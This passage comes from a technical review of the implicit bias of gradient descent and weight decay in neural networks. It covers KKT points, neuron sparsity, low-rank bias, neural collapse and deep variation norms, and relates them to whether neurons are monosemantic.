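| Network | Condition at the KKT point | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | None | Global | Not even local |
| Two layers, some connections missing | None | Not even local | Not even local |
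| Two layers, some connections missing | No neuron has zero weights | Global | Not even local |
| Two layers, some connections missing | No neuron's weighted sum is zero on any example | Global | Local, but may not be global |
| Two layers, shared weights | No neuron's weighted sum is zero on any example | Not even local | Not even local |
| Three or more layers, fully connected | None | Global | Not even local |
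| Three or more layers, some connections missing | No neuron's weighted sum is zero on any example | Not even local | Not even local |

Neurons with zero weights are the only obstacle for two-layer linear networks without shared weights, but ReLU networks have another, which network P from the first section illustrates. If all four compass inputs are labeled +1 and each of P's four neurons has an output weight of 1, gradient flow can converge to exactly this network, whose squared weights sum to 8. Two neurons pointing along (1, 1) and (−1, −1) can produce the same four outputs with a sum of 5.66. The four-neuron network is therefore a KKT point with too many neurons, rather than too few as in the linear case. If each compass point counts as a feature, its neurons are also monosemantic, while each neuron in the two-neuron network responds to two features.

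This second example depends on a finely tuned starting point. Each of P's neurons is exactly on the edge of firing on its neighbours' inputs, and a slight tilt would make it fire on one of those inputs and turn toward it. The condition on weighted sums excludes such cases and guarantees a local optimum, but a local optimum can still have a larger sum of squares than necessary. If we add a third input, (0, −1), to the first example, gradient flow can converge to a local optimum with a sum of squares of 10, although two neurons can achieve about 5.14.

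With three or more layers, the same condition no longer guarantees even a local optimum. The counterexample has one training input, (1, 1), and two separate chains of neurons that each supply half the output. If the chains start equal, they stay equal. With three layers, this gives an objective value of 3.78, whereas a single chain supplying the whole output would give 3. With two layers, the two values would be the same. In deep ReLU networks, the condition still guarantees only that each layer is locally optimal when the other layers are held fixed.

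### Symmetric data and three extra points

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, found conditions under which two-layer networks with two or more neurons reach the global optimum. The networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The training data must be linearly separable, meaning that a single weighted sum can classify them, and symmetric, meaning that for every input x they also contain −x with the opposite label. The initial weights must be sufficiently small.

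The proof follows training from the start, when the weights are tiny and all outputs are close to zero. Every example then has the same influence, and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron turns toward the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, or toward the opposite direction. From then on, the network behaves like one with two neurons, whatever its width. The two directions converge to w* and −w*, where w* is the direction of the linear classifier with the largest margin. The kinks of the two neurons cancel, so the network computes a linear function. This happens unless all neurons initially turn the same way, so with m neurons its probability is at least 1 − 2^−(m−1), or 99.8% for ten neurons.

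This proof of neuron sparsity holds at finite width, but it relies on small initial weights as well as the margin. Even with symmetric data, KKT points can have suboptimal margins and complicated class boundaries. The proof excludes these points by tracking the whole path of training.

Without symmetry in the data, training can easily miss the global optimum. Lyu and colleagues add three examples with the label +1 to any linearly separable data set. One is far out along w*, and the other two are far out on opposite sides of it, barely on the positive side of the boundary. From small initial weights, the network then almost always converges to a function that a single neuron can represent, which has a straight class boundary. The classifier with the largest margin has a bent boundary, so it needs neurons in at least two directions. Training again finds fewer neurons than the optimum has, so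 small initial weights can produce neuron sparsity even when training fails to maximize the margin.

They also proved that once the weights are large and their direction is close enough to a local optimum, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin. From then on, more training will not move the network out of a poor local optimum.

### What a KKT point implies about the number of neurons

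In a two-layer ReLU network, the KKT equation does limit the neuron directions. If no neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero on a training example, a neuron with input weights w and output weight a satisfies

w = a Σ λ_i y_i x_i,

where y_i is the label of input x_i and the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron fires. Two neurons that fire on the same examples and have output weights of the same sign must therefore point in the same direction. This limits the number of directions to twice the number of ways a neuron can divide the examples into those on which it fires and the rest.

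That number is finite but enormous. For 256 examples with 15 inputs and no biases, there can be about 8 × 10²² divisions, but 256 neurons are enough for a global optimum. Even this limit does not hold in a deeper network, because the weight on each example also depends on the neuron's connections to later layers, which differ between neurons.

Extra width doesn't remove the poor KKT points. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) proves that splitting a neuron into suitably scaled copies turns a KKT point of a narrow network into a KKT point of a wider one, in both two-layer and deep networks. The one-neuron solution with cost 8 is therefore also a KKT point of a network with 1,000 neurons, all of which may be active.

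Convergence to a KKT point alone thus gives no useful limit on the number of neuron directions, which may be higher or lower than at the optimum. To infer that the number is small, we need a further assumption, such as global optimality. The counting argument of the previous section would then apply again, but a sparse optimum may still be one of many. Ji and Telgarsky give a condition under which a finite two-layer network of squared ReLU neurons comes close to the global optimum. At some time during training, every possible direction must have a neuron of each output sign within a small distance ε, and every neuron must already be within ε of its final direction. The normalized margin is then within 4ε of the best possible. With 15 inputs and ε = 0.1, this requires about 10¹⁵ neurons of each sign. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, since Chizat and Bach's networks of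 1,000 neurons behaved as predicted.

The alternative is to assume that the initial weights are small and the data simple enough for neurons to align early, as in the leaky ReLU proof. That proof covers only two-layer networks on linearly separable data. The general results for deep ReLU networks prove neither early alignment nor global optimality.

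## Check what weight decay favours in a deep network

Suppose training did find the deep network that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. In a two-layer network, this sum reduces to an L1 penalty on neurons, which favours using few of them. With more layers, it reduces to a different penalty, which favours low rank, meaning that the network passes its information through a small number of dimensions.

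### Deep linear networks

The shift is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, where the L weight matrices multiply into a single matrix A. Any matrix stretches its input along perpendicular directions by factors called singular values. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

With one neuron per layer, A is a single number σ, the product of L weights. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size, σ^(1/L), which gives Lσ^(2/L). In a wider network each singular value can have a chain of its own, and the cheapest way to represent A costs

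L · Σ σ_i^(2/L).

This is L times a power of the Schatten quasi-norm of A, which raises each singular value to a power below 1 when L is greater than 2. The table compares a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 with a matrix that stretches two directions by 1 each.

| Layers L | Cost of (2, 0) | Cost of (1, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 1.41 |
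| 10 | 11.5 | 20 | 1.74 |

With two layers, the weight decay penalty is the same for both matrices. With more layers, the first matrix has the lower penalty, by a growing margin. As the number of layers L grows, the penalty divided by L approaches the matrix's rank, which is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

A low-rank solution can still have many nonzero entries. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, recalls that depth also strengthens the preference for sparsity in the diagonal linear networks of the previous section. Their penalty is L · Σ |β_i|^(2/L), so with four layers it is 14.9 for β = (3, 4) and 9.8 for β = (0, 6). In a fully connected network, the same formula applies to the singular values of β instead of its entries. The only singular value of β is its length, so the penalty for (3, 4) falls to 8.9 while the penalty for (0, 6) stays at 9.8. Depth doesn't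 make the fully connected network prefer the sparse solution, because rotating β leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Deep ReLU networks and the loss of convexity

Ongie and Parhi proved that deep ReLU networks share much of this geometry. Their penalty is the sum of squares divided by the number of layers, L, with biases left out. Multiplying a function by a positive number c multiplies its penalty by c^(2/L). The penalty of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their penalties, because two networks can run side by side. Raising the penalty to the power L/2 gives a quasi-norm, except that constant functions have zero penalty. A quasi-norm grows in proportion to the function, as a norm does, but it can violate the triangle inequality.

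For a true norm, the functions of size at most 1 form a convex set, so averaging two of them never gives a size above 1. Two rank-one matrices show that the weight-decay penalty breaks this rule in networks with more than two layers. Matrix A leaves the first input direction unchanged and removes the second, and B does the opposite. Each has a penalty of 1 per layer at any depth. Their average scales both directions by ½, so its penalty per layer is 2 · (½)^(2/L), where L is the number of layers. This equals 1 for two layers, 1.26 for three and 1.41 for four.

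The same happens with ReLU. The functions (ReLU(x₁), 0) and (0, ReLU(x₂)) each need one chain of L weights of size 1, so each has a penalty of at most 1. The average of the two functions scales two directions by ½ where both inputs are positive. Its penalty is at least 1.41 for L = 4, according to a bound that Ongie and Parhi derive from the singular values. Their general result holds for L > 2 if the network has at least two inputs and two outputs and the set of possible inputs has an interior, so it doesn't cover a classifier with a single output.

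In the two-layer theory, convexity made the first-order conditions sufficient for a global optimum, and the linearity of the L1 penalty meant that surplus neurons could be removed without increasing the training objective. In a deep network, the average of two functions with equal weight-decay penalties can have a larger penalty than either, so neither argument carries over.

A nonconvex penalty can favour sparsity, since an exponent below 1 penalizes many small values more heavily, relative to one large value, than a sum of absolute values does. But in the linear case the penalized values are singular values, and a network can have few nonzero singular values while using many neurons. These results also concern only the plain sum of squares, not path-type or group norms.

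Ongie and Parhi do prove that, for n distinct training examples, some optimal function needs at most n² neurons in each hidden layer. Any wider network that minimizes the penalized loss also represents an optimal function. For 256 examples, n² is 65,536, whereas 240 neurons were enough in the two-layer case. The theorem shows that an infinitely wide network is unnecessary, but it gives no reason to expect few neurons.

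Depth also changes which functions weight decay favours. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that a two-layer function with a low weight penalty is always close to a narrow network. If the penalty is R, slightly more than 3R²/ε² neurons can approximate the function with a root-mean-square error of ε. For example, a function with a penalty of 5 needs about 300 neurons for an error of 0.5, regardless of the number of training examples. This supports neuron sparsity better than the bound of n neurons does, but the result is only approximate and applies to one particular distribution of inputs.

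They also describe functions for which the required weight norm grows polynomially with the number of inputs in a three-layer network, but exponentially in a two-layer one. So even if a deep network can compute a function with a small weight norm, a single hidden layer with few neurons may not be able to.

### Adding linear layers

*The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (Ongie and Willett, 2022) separates the effect of depth from that of extra expressive power by adding linear layers before the ReLU layer of a two-layer network. The linear layers multiply into one matrix, so the deeper network represents exactly the same functions, and only their weight-decay penalties change. The penalty on the input weights becomes a Schatten penalty, which favours neurons whose input weights lie in a common low-dimensional subspace.

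Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, describe this preference in terms of the function f. The gradient of f at an input shows how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. They multiply the gradient by its transpose, average this matrix over the inputs, and call the rank of the average the index rank of f. It is the number of independent input directions along which f varies. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has index rank 2, while a sawtooth function of x₁ alone has index rank 1, however many teeth it has or neurons it needs.

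If r is the index rank, R₂ the two-layer cost and R_L the cost per layer with L layers in total, they proved that

R₂^(2/L) ≤ R_L ≤ r^((L−2)/L) · R₂^(2/L).

As L grows, R_L approaches r. For a function with r = 2 whose many neurons give it a two-layer cost of 200, the upper bound on the cost falls to 5.0 with ten layers and 2.4 with 50. A function with the same index rank and a two-layer cost of 2 has a cost of at most 2 at any greater depth. Adding layers therefore removes most of the difference in cost between a function with a few neurons and one with very many, as long as both vary along the same number of input directions.

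In a small data set from the same paper, adding a linear layer changes which solution weight decay favours. The outputs have to be 0 at the origin and 1 at the points (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.94, 0.34). One solution uses two neurons, each pointing at one of the two points. Another, |x₁|/0.94, uses two neurons pointing in opposite directions along the first axis. In a two-layer network, their penalties are 2 and 2.13, so weight decay favours the first. With one linear layer added, the formulas of Ongie and Willett give 1.87 and 1.65, so it favours the second. The extra layer reduces the number of input directions that matter from two to one, but not the number of neurons.

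This preference has limits. Ongie and Willett placed training points on two rays from the origin. When the rays were 99 degrees apart, the three-layer solution with the smallest weight-decay penalty had all its neurons along one line. At 94 degrees, a solution with neurons along both rays had a smaller penalty. Aligning all neurons along one line can also require many more of them, because points with different labels that were far apart may end up close together on the line. Parkinson and colleagues give an example with 32 points generated by ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which has a penalty of 2 in a two-layer network. The best solution they found that varies along only one direction has a two-layer penalty of about 287.5, and its penalty stays above 2 until the network has 17 layers.

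Parkinson and colleagues proved that if the target varies along only r directions (its index rank), the optimal solution for a network with enough layers varies noticeably along at most r directions, regardless of the number of examples. If "noticeably" means a root-mean-square slope above 0.1, twelve layers are enough for a target with r = 2 and a two-layer cost of 2.

In their experiments, the targets had 20 inputs and an index rank of 1, 2 or 5. They trained networks with and without linear layers, up to L = 9, and counted the directions along which the learned function had a slope above 0.001. Adding linear layers often shrank the slopes along unneeded directions by many orders of magnitude, and it improved predictions on new data, including inputs from a wider range than the training set. The learned functions often still varied along more directions than the target, but the number of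 directions almost always matched when the labels had a little noise and the depth was well chosen.

These findings don't carry over to ordinary deep networks. When Parkinson and colleagues added ReLU layers instead of linear ones, using data that varied along a single direction, the extra layers didn't concentrate the learned function on few directions or improve its predictions. The index-rank results therefore apply to weight matrices that multiply each other with no activation in between, which also occur in attention layers.

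### The bottleneck rank

For networks with ReLU at every layer, Jacot uses a different notion of rank, the bottleneck rank. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number k such that the function can be written as a map from the input to k numbers followed by a map from those numbers to the output, with both maps continuous and piecewise linear. A second notion, the Jacobian rank, is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly.

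Jacot proved that, as depth goes to infinity, the weight decay penalty per layer ends up between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank, and conjectured that it equals the bottleneck rank. The upper bound holds because, once the network has compressed its input to k positive numbers, a further layer can pass them on unchanged with k weights of size 1. In a very deep network, these copying layers contribute nearly all of the penalty, so making k small reduces it most.

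The optimal function can have a lower rank than the function that generated the data. A rank-1 function can fit any finite training set by mapping the examples to points on a line and then mapping each point to its output. If the data stay fixed while depth increases, the optimal function therefore approaches rank 1. Jacot also showed that fitting more examples this way requires steeper functions, which weight decay penalises more. This suggests that the optimal function has the correct rank at a range of intermediate depths.

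Jacot trained a 13-layer network of width 100 on 500 examples from a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. In the middle layers, the activations had about four large singular values, and the ReLU changed almost nothing. The squared weight norm averaged about 6 per layer, higher than the rank of 4, because the first and last layers have to compress and decode. Gradient descent never found a solution whose rank was too low, even in very deep networks, possibly because it stopped at a local minimum. In a follow-up, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), greater depth did lead to lower rank, but beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero.

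A function's bottleneck rank and index rank can differ. A function with a single output has bottleneck rank at most 1, because the output is one number. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has bottleneck rank 1 but index rank 2. The single number in its bottleneck depends on both inputs, so a narrow bottleneck is no evidence that the network depends on only a few properties of its input.

### Ten classes with shared neurons

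Classification is a more direct test, because we can treat the classes as features and check whether each has its own neurons. Trained classifiers often show neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up with nearly the same vector in the last hidden layer and the class vectors spread out as evenly as possible. Deep neural collapse is the same pattern in earlier layers. In a ReLU network without biases, the class vectors in deep neural collapse are at right angles to each other. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two such vectors can't share an active neuron, and each neuron responds to at most one class.

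Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, studied a simplified model that treats the inputs to the last L layers as free variables and applies weight decay to both them and the weights. They proved that this arrangement, deep neural collapse, does not minimise the total of training loss and weight decay penalty when the model has at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and at least ten classes. They constructed a solution that has a lower total loss and whose rank grows only with the square root of the number of classes.

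For ten classes, the construction uses five kinds of neuron in the intermediate layers, labelled A to E. Each class activates a different one of the ten possible pairs, such as AB or CE. Neurons of kind A therefore fire on four classes, AB, AC, AD and AE. In the last hidden layer, ten kinds of neuron each fire on three classes, and the output layer combines them to identify each class.

The intermediate layers have half as many neuron directions as in deep neural collapse, so they have more neuron sparsity, but every neuron responds to several classes. If the classes count as features, weight decay here favours a few polysemantic neurons over a larger number of monosemantic ones, which is the opposite of what the argument about large models requires.

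Súkeník and colleagues also found low-rank solutions on standard image data sets. Strong weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers led to low rank. With weak weight decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, training often ended at deep neural collapse even though a solution with lower regularised loss existed. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the theory to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. They explain why collapse persists by showing that it is more common in the loss landscape than other solutions where training could stop.

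Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, showed that a preference for low rank doesn't require weight decay. They studied linear layers on top of free input vectors, trained with the cross-entropy loss alone. Suppose five matrices are multiplied, each with squared weights that sum to 1. Collapse with ten classes spreads each matrix's weights over nine dimensions, and the overall size of the product is 1/81. If the weights are concentrated in two dimensions, the size is 1/4. The ten classes must then sit only 36 degrees apart around a circle, but the outputs are large enough that the margin is still higher, at about 0.0068 compared with 0.0041 for collapse.

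They proved that in the limit of great depth this circle is the best arrangement among solutions with a certain symmetry. The circle is a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margin when a network has fewer dimensions than classes. If each class is a feature, the circle is also superposition, with ten features in two dimensions. So even networks wide enough to give every class its own dimension can end up in superposition.

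Early training can also favour low rank. When the weights are small and there are more than two matrices, large singular values grow by a larger percentage than small ones, at least from the structured initial weights that Garrod and colleagues analysed. In wide networks with random initial weights, the singular values develop almost equally at first, which weakens the effect. Garrod and colleagues tested both predictions on two image data sets by adding ReLU layers to the end of ResNet-20, an image network. As predicted, the rank of the average class outputs fell as they added layers and generally rose as they made the layers wider. Lower rank usually went with worse predictions on new images.

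The evidence is more mixed for the architectures closest to language models. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that with residual connections and layer normalization the optimum is approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets closer as depth grows. The preference for very low rank in plain deep networks therefore may not carry over to transformers. Collapse at the last layer also doesn't show how a transformer represents the many properties of its input that are not output classes.

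Plain networks often become low-rank in practice. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) describe this as a widely observed property of the weights and activations of deeper networks, and use it to derive better guarantees for predictions on new data. But the strength of weight decay matters. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), MLPs trained on one data set with a weight decay of 0.001 developed low-rank weights that lined up with the activations, but the weights and activations did not line up when weight decay was 0.0001 or less.

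### A subspace does not come with axes

Low rank limits the number of dimensions a network uses but doesn't divide them into features. In a deep linear network, we can rotate the values in any hidden layer and apply the opposite rotation to the next layer's weights. This changes neither the function nor the sum of squared weights. So if a layer uses a four-dimensional subspace, weight decay doesn't favour any particular set of four perpendicular axes for that subspace.

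ReLU breaks part of this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. But the symmetry under rotation remains wherever all the values stay positive, as they can in the middle layers of Jacot's networks. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one input as (2, 1) and another as (1, 2). Rotating both vectors by 10 degrees gives (1.80, 1.33) and (0.64, 2.14). All four numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the next layer can undo the rotation without increasing the weight decay penalty. If each original neuron represented one property, each new neuron responds to both.

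The dimension of the subspace doesn't determine the number of features either. The circle of classes fits ten features into two dimensions, and rotating the whole circle gives an equally good solution. An auditor who finds that a layer uses only four dimensions could describe its state with four numbers, but would still need to find how many features those numbers encode and the direction of each feature.

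## Check whether the chosen norm counts neurons

Theorists have studied deep networks under several penalties besides weight decay. With one hidden layer, most of these reduce to the variation norm, so the choice hardly matters. With more layers, they can favour different networks, and only some give a reason to expect few neurons. Before using a theorem about a deep network's norm as evidence for few neurons, we need to check whether that norm penalizes each extra neuron.

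### Building a deep norm layer by layer

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) constructs a norm for deep networks one layer at a time. The construction starts with all functions w · x + b whose weights and bias stay within fixed bounds, applies the activation function to each, and forms every weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. These sums and their limits are the two-layer functions with a norm of at most 1. Applying the activation function to them and summing in the same way gives the three-layer functions with a norm of at most 1, and so on. At each depth, the norm of any other function is the factor by which this set must grow to include it.

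For a finite ReLU network, the path norm is an upper bound on this norm. It is computed by multiplying the norm of each first-layer neuron's input weight vector by the absolute values of the weights along each path from that neuron to the output, then adding up the products. With two layers, this is the sum of |a||w| from the two-layer theory.

Capping the sum of absolute weights at 1 doesn't exclude any ReLU network, because ReLU neurons can be rescaled. This fails for GELU and for SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU, since rescaling their input changes the shape of the curve. Nakhleh and Nowak therefore use normalized activations,

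σ_s(t) = σ(st)/s,

and allow every scale s > 0. A GELU neuron whose input weights are s times too large then counts as s times a neuron with the activation σ_s. At t = 0.1, the normalized GELU is 0.054 for s = 1, 0.084 for s = 10 and 0.100 for s = 100. The last value is what ReLU gives, and ReLU is the limit as s grows.

They proved that the GELU norm of a function is at most its ReLU norm, and that the ReLU norm is at most the GELU norm times a factor that grows like 1.516^L, where L is the number of layers. For SiLU the factor grows like 1.400^L. These bounds are weak for deep networks, since 1.516^L is about a billion at 50 layers. Even two norms that always agree within a factor of 2 can have different minimizers, so a sparsity result for ReLU wouldn't automatically hold for GELU.

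### Removing a neuron or thinning its inputs

Other deep norms treat all the outgoing weights of a neuron as a group. *Neural reproducing kernel Banach spaces and representer theorems for deep networks* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2024) adds up the lengths of these groups. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each length by the length of the neuron's input weights before adding. Parhi and Nowak do the same but measure the outgoing weights by the sum of their absolute values.

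A small example shows how these choices differ. Neurons A, B and C have fixed input weights of length 1 and feed neurons X, Y and Z in the next layer. On two training examples, A outputs 9 and 0, B outputs 0 and 9, and C outputs 5 and 5. The table gives the weighted sums that X, Y and Z must receive on the two training examples, and two 3-by-3 weight matrices that produce those sums. Each row lists the weights from A, B and C.

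| Receiving neuron | Required sums | Matrix with C | Matrix without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Z | 9, 9 | 0, 0, 1.8 | 1, 1, 0 |

The penalties rank the two matrices differently:

| Penalty | Matrix with C | Matrix without C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total of absolute weights entering a neuron (Nakhleh and Nowak) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Sum of the lengths of outgoing weights (Bartolucci and colleagues, Shenouda and colleagues) | 3.8 | 2.83 |
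| Sum of absolute outgoing weights (Parhi and Nowak) | 3.8 | 4 |

Nakhleh and Nowak's norm limits the weights entering each neuron, so each row of the matrix is a separate problem. The lowest-norm way to give Z its input is a single weight from C. This reduces Z's inputs from two to one but keeps all three sending neurons.

The sum of group lengths is smallest when C is removed. A and B are already in use, and giving each a second outgoing weight of 1 raises its length only from 1 to 1.41. Using C instead adds 1.8 to the sum, and combining a smaller weight on C with A and B doesn't give a smaller sum than removing C. With C removed, A and B each send output to two receiving neurons, which matters for whether neurons are monosemantic.

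Parhi and Nowak's penalty can also switch off whole neurons, but here it keeps C, because a sum of absolute values doesn't reduce the penalty for reusing A and B. Nakhleh and Nowak agree that group norms, especially those based on lengths, encourage a network to drop neurons, whereas their own norm only encourages each neuron to use few inputs.

An experiment by Shenouda and colleagues shows a similar contrast in training. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 150 neurons and three outputs on 50 examples labeled by a random five-neuron network. Five neurons remained active with weight decay, 85 with an L1 penalty on individual weights, and 130 with no penalty. The L1 penalty isn't the path norm, but it too can set many weights to zero without removing the neurons they belong to.

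### Which penalty is weight decay

Only the sum of squared weights is ordinary weight decay. The group norm of Shenouda and colleagues follows from it for one ReLU layer with the rest of the network fixed. As in a two-layer network, rescaling each neuron's input and output weight vectors to equal length makes half the sum of their squared weights equal to the product of their lengths. A deep network that minimizes loss plus weight decay therefore also minimizes this group penalty in each ReLU layer, given that layer's inputs and required outputs. In the example above, weight decay would remove C.

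The result for one layer supports neuron sparsity in deep networks better than the preference for low rank does, which appears when all layers can change together. But applying it to each layer doesn't give a group norm for the whole network. In a plain deep network, each matrix between two ReLU layers holds the output weights of one and the input weights of the next, so the network can't rescale the layers independently. Weight decay on the whole network instead gives the quasi-norm that Ongie and Parhi describe. A transformer's MLP layer has separate input and output matrices, so the group norm fits it more closely, at least with ReLU and before we account for normalization.

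Researchers choose the other penalties because they make the analysis easier. The path norm, for example, grows in proportion to the function. Doubling every weight in a four-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies both the output and the path norm by 16. It multiplies the sum of squares by only 4, and a group penalty that adds up the lengths of each neuron's outgoing weight vector by only 2.

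For a ReLU network whose first-layer weights are within the fixed limits, Nakhleh and Nowak proved that

path norm ≤ (sum of squared weights / L)^(L/2).

A four-layer network of this kind whose squared weights sum to 4 or less has a path norm of at most 1. The limits on how complex a function of small norm can be therefore also apply to networks with a small weight decay penalty. But penalizing the norm and using weight decay can favor different functions, as the example of A, B and C shows.

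### How many neurons are enough

Several of these papers prove representer theorems, which guarantee that a network of limited width attains the lowest possible sum of loss and penalty. For N training examples, one output and L layers of weights, Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem allows up to N^(L−ℓ) neurons in hidden layer ℓ. With 1,000 examples and four layers of weights, the limits are 10⁹, 10⁶ and 10³ neurons in the first, second and third hidden layers.

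The powers reflect how the norm is built. The output needs at most N neurons in the last hidden layer, by the same kind of counting argument as in the two-layer case. Each of those neurons applies the activation to its own function, which may need another N neurons in the layer below. The table compares the theorems' limits for this network.

| Theorem | Hidden layer 1 | Hidden layer 2 | Hidden layer 3 |
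|---|---|---|---|
| Nakhleh and Nowak | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| Bartolucci and colleagues | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| Shenouda and colleagues, for weight decay | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| Parhi and Nowak, with 10 dimensions between ReLU layers | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 10³ |

Nakhleh and Nowak say the limits for group norms are smaller than their own, and leave open whether theirs can be improved. But Bartolucci and colleagues prove only that each hidden layer needs at most N times as many neurons as the next, which gives the same powers of N as Nakhleh and Nowak's limits when the network has one output. Parhi and Nowak get smaller limits because their networks have skip connections and a narrow linear layer between ReLU layers, which fixes in advance how many dimensions pass from one to the next. Bartolucci and colleagues consider this restriction unnatural and remove it.

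None of these limits is small, but as in the two-layer case, an optimal network may need far fewer neurons, and other optima may use more. Parhi and Nowak also point out that their results don't cover the algorithms for finding the solution.

Shenouda and colleagues give a sharper limit that depends on what the network has learned. If the values of a layer's neurons span r dimensions over the training set, and its output vectors span q dimensions, then some equally good network has at most r × q neurons in that layer. Weight decay favours low rank in deep networks, so a narrow layer can be enough.

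They tested this on two image classifiers trained with weight decay. In the last hidden layer of one, VGG-19, both ranks were about 10, so about 100 of its 512 neurons should be enough. They solved a separate optimization problem after training and found a replacement layer with 99 neurons and almost the same accuracy. In the other classifier, AlexNet, they cut the last hidden layer from 4,096 neurons to 555. The training loss barely changed, but the network's sum of squared weights fell from 1,141.5 to 961.5, so the solution with fewer neurons was clearly better by the standard of weight decay. Training had therefore stopped well short of the optimum that the theorems assume.

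### Depth saturation and the pyramid

For ReLU networks with a single input between −1 and 1, Nakhleh and Nowak proved that a function's norm, as they define it, is at most its two-layer value at any depth and at least half of it. They call this depth saturation. With GELU or SiLU, the norm may differ from its two-layer value by a factor that grows with depth.

ReLU sets the negative parts of a function to zero. This can create new kinks, but the size of each is limited by the slope where the function crosses zero. In their proof, Nakhleh and Nowak add up all changes in slope and a term for each end of the interval. Applying ReLU never increases this total. It is at most 2 for the linear functions at the start of the construction, so it stays at most 2 however many layers follow. The two-layer norm can't exceed this total, which gives the factor of 2.

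The factor of 2 can't be smaller. Consider a function that is zero up to −½, rises with slope 0.1 until ½ and then falls with slope −0.8. Its slope changes by 0.1 and then by 0.9, so its two-layer norm is 1. Applying ReLU flattens the function where it falls below zero, which adds a slope change of 0.8. The resulting function has a norm of at most 1 with three layers but at least 1.8 with two. If we make the initial slope smaller and keep the sum of the first two slope changes at 1, the two-layer norm gets as close to 2 as we like.

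With one input, the norm therefore still mainly measures how much the slope changes, whatever the depth, and this can differ greatly from the number of neurons. The parabola x²/4 has a norm of at most 1.5 at every depth, although no finite ReLU network can represent it exactly. By contrast, a triangle function composed with itself ten times is a sawtooth with 1,023 kinks between 0 and 1. A deep network can compute this sawtooth with ten hidden layers of three neurons each, but the sawtooth's norm is more than a million at any depth. The squared weights and biases of that 30-neuron network sum to only about 690, so weight decay penalizes the sawtooth far less than the path norm does.

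With several inputs, depth does add new functions. One example is a pyramid with its peak at the origin:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|).

A three-layer network can represent the two-input pyramid with five neurons. Four compute the absolute values, two for each input, since |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), and the fifth combines the results. The path norm is at most 5, because the four paths through the first layer and the fifth neuron's bias each contribute 1. In a two-layer network, pyramids with more than one input have an infinite variation norm, so no finite number of neurons can represent them exactly. A function can therefore need only a few neurons in a deep network even when its two-layer norm is infinite.

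Functions of small norm still can't oscillate rapidly along any straight line in input space, because on a line they behave like functions of one input. Apart from special examples such as the pyramid, little is known about what a third layer adds, and Nakhleh and Nowak leave open whether a fourth adds more.

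## Check residual connections, biases and smooth activations

The margin results for deep networks assume homogeneity, and three common components break it. If we multiply all parameters by c, a bias in a later layer grows by a lower power of c than the terms beside it. A residual connection passes its input on without multiplying it by any weight. GELU and other smooth activations change shape as their input grows. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that most of the margin theory still holds with these components. The proof relies on the weights growing without limit, which makes the terms that break homogeneity negligible, including the residual connections themselves.

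### Near-homogeneity and homogenization

In an exactly homogeneous network of order M, the output f and its gradient with respect to the parameters θ satisfy ∇f · θ = M f. Cai and colleagues allow an error:

|∇f(θ) · θ − M f(θ)| ≤ p′(|θ|),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most M without negative coefficients. The error can therefore grow like |θ|^(M−1), one power more slowly than the output. Similar polynomials have to bound the output and the gradient. The network a · ReLU(w · x) + b, for example, meets the definition with M = 2, because the left-hand side is |b|, which is at most |θ|.

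Dividing by the leading power of the parameter scale gives the network's homogenization:

f_H(θ) = limit of f(rθ) / r^M as r goes to infinity.

In the example, f_H is a · ReLU(w · x), because the bias grows like r and the divisor like r², so the bias term vanishes. In a deeper network, all biases after the first layer vanish in the same way. First-layer biases remain because they grow at the same rate as the weights next to them. GELU becomes ReLU in the limit, as in the previous section.

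The outputs of f and f_H differ by at most p_a(|θ|), a polynomial of degree M − 1 or less that Cai and colleagues calculate from p. In the example, it is |θ|. Their second assumption, strong separability, requires the average exponential loss over the n examples to fall below e^(−p_a(|θ|))/n at some point in training. Every example's margin is then larger than p_a(|θ|), so the homogenized network f_H, with the same weights, also classifies every training example correctly.

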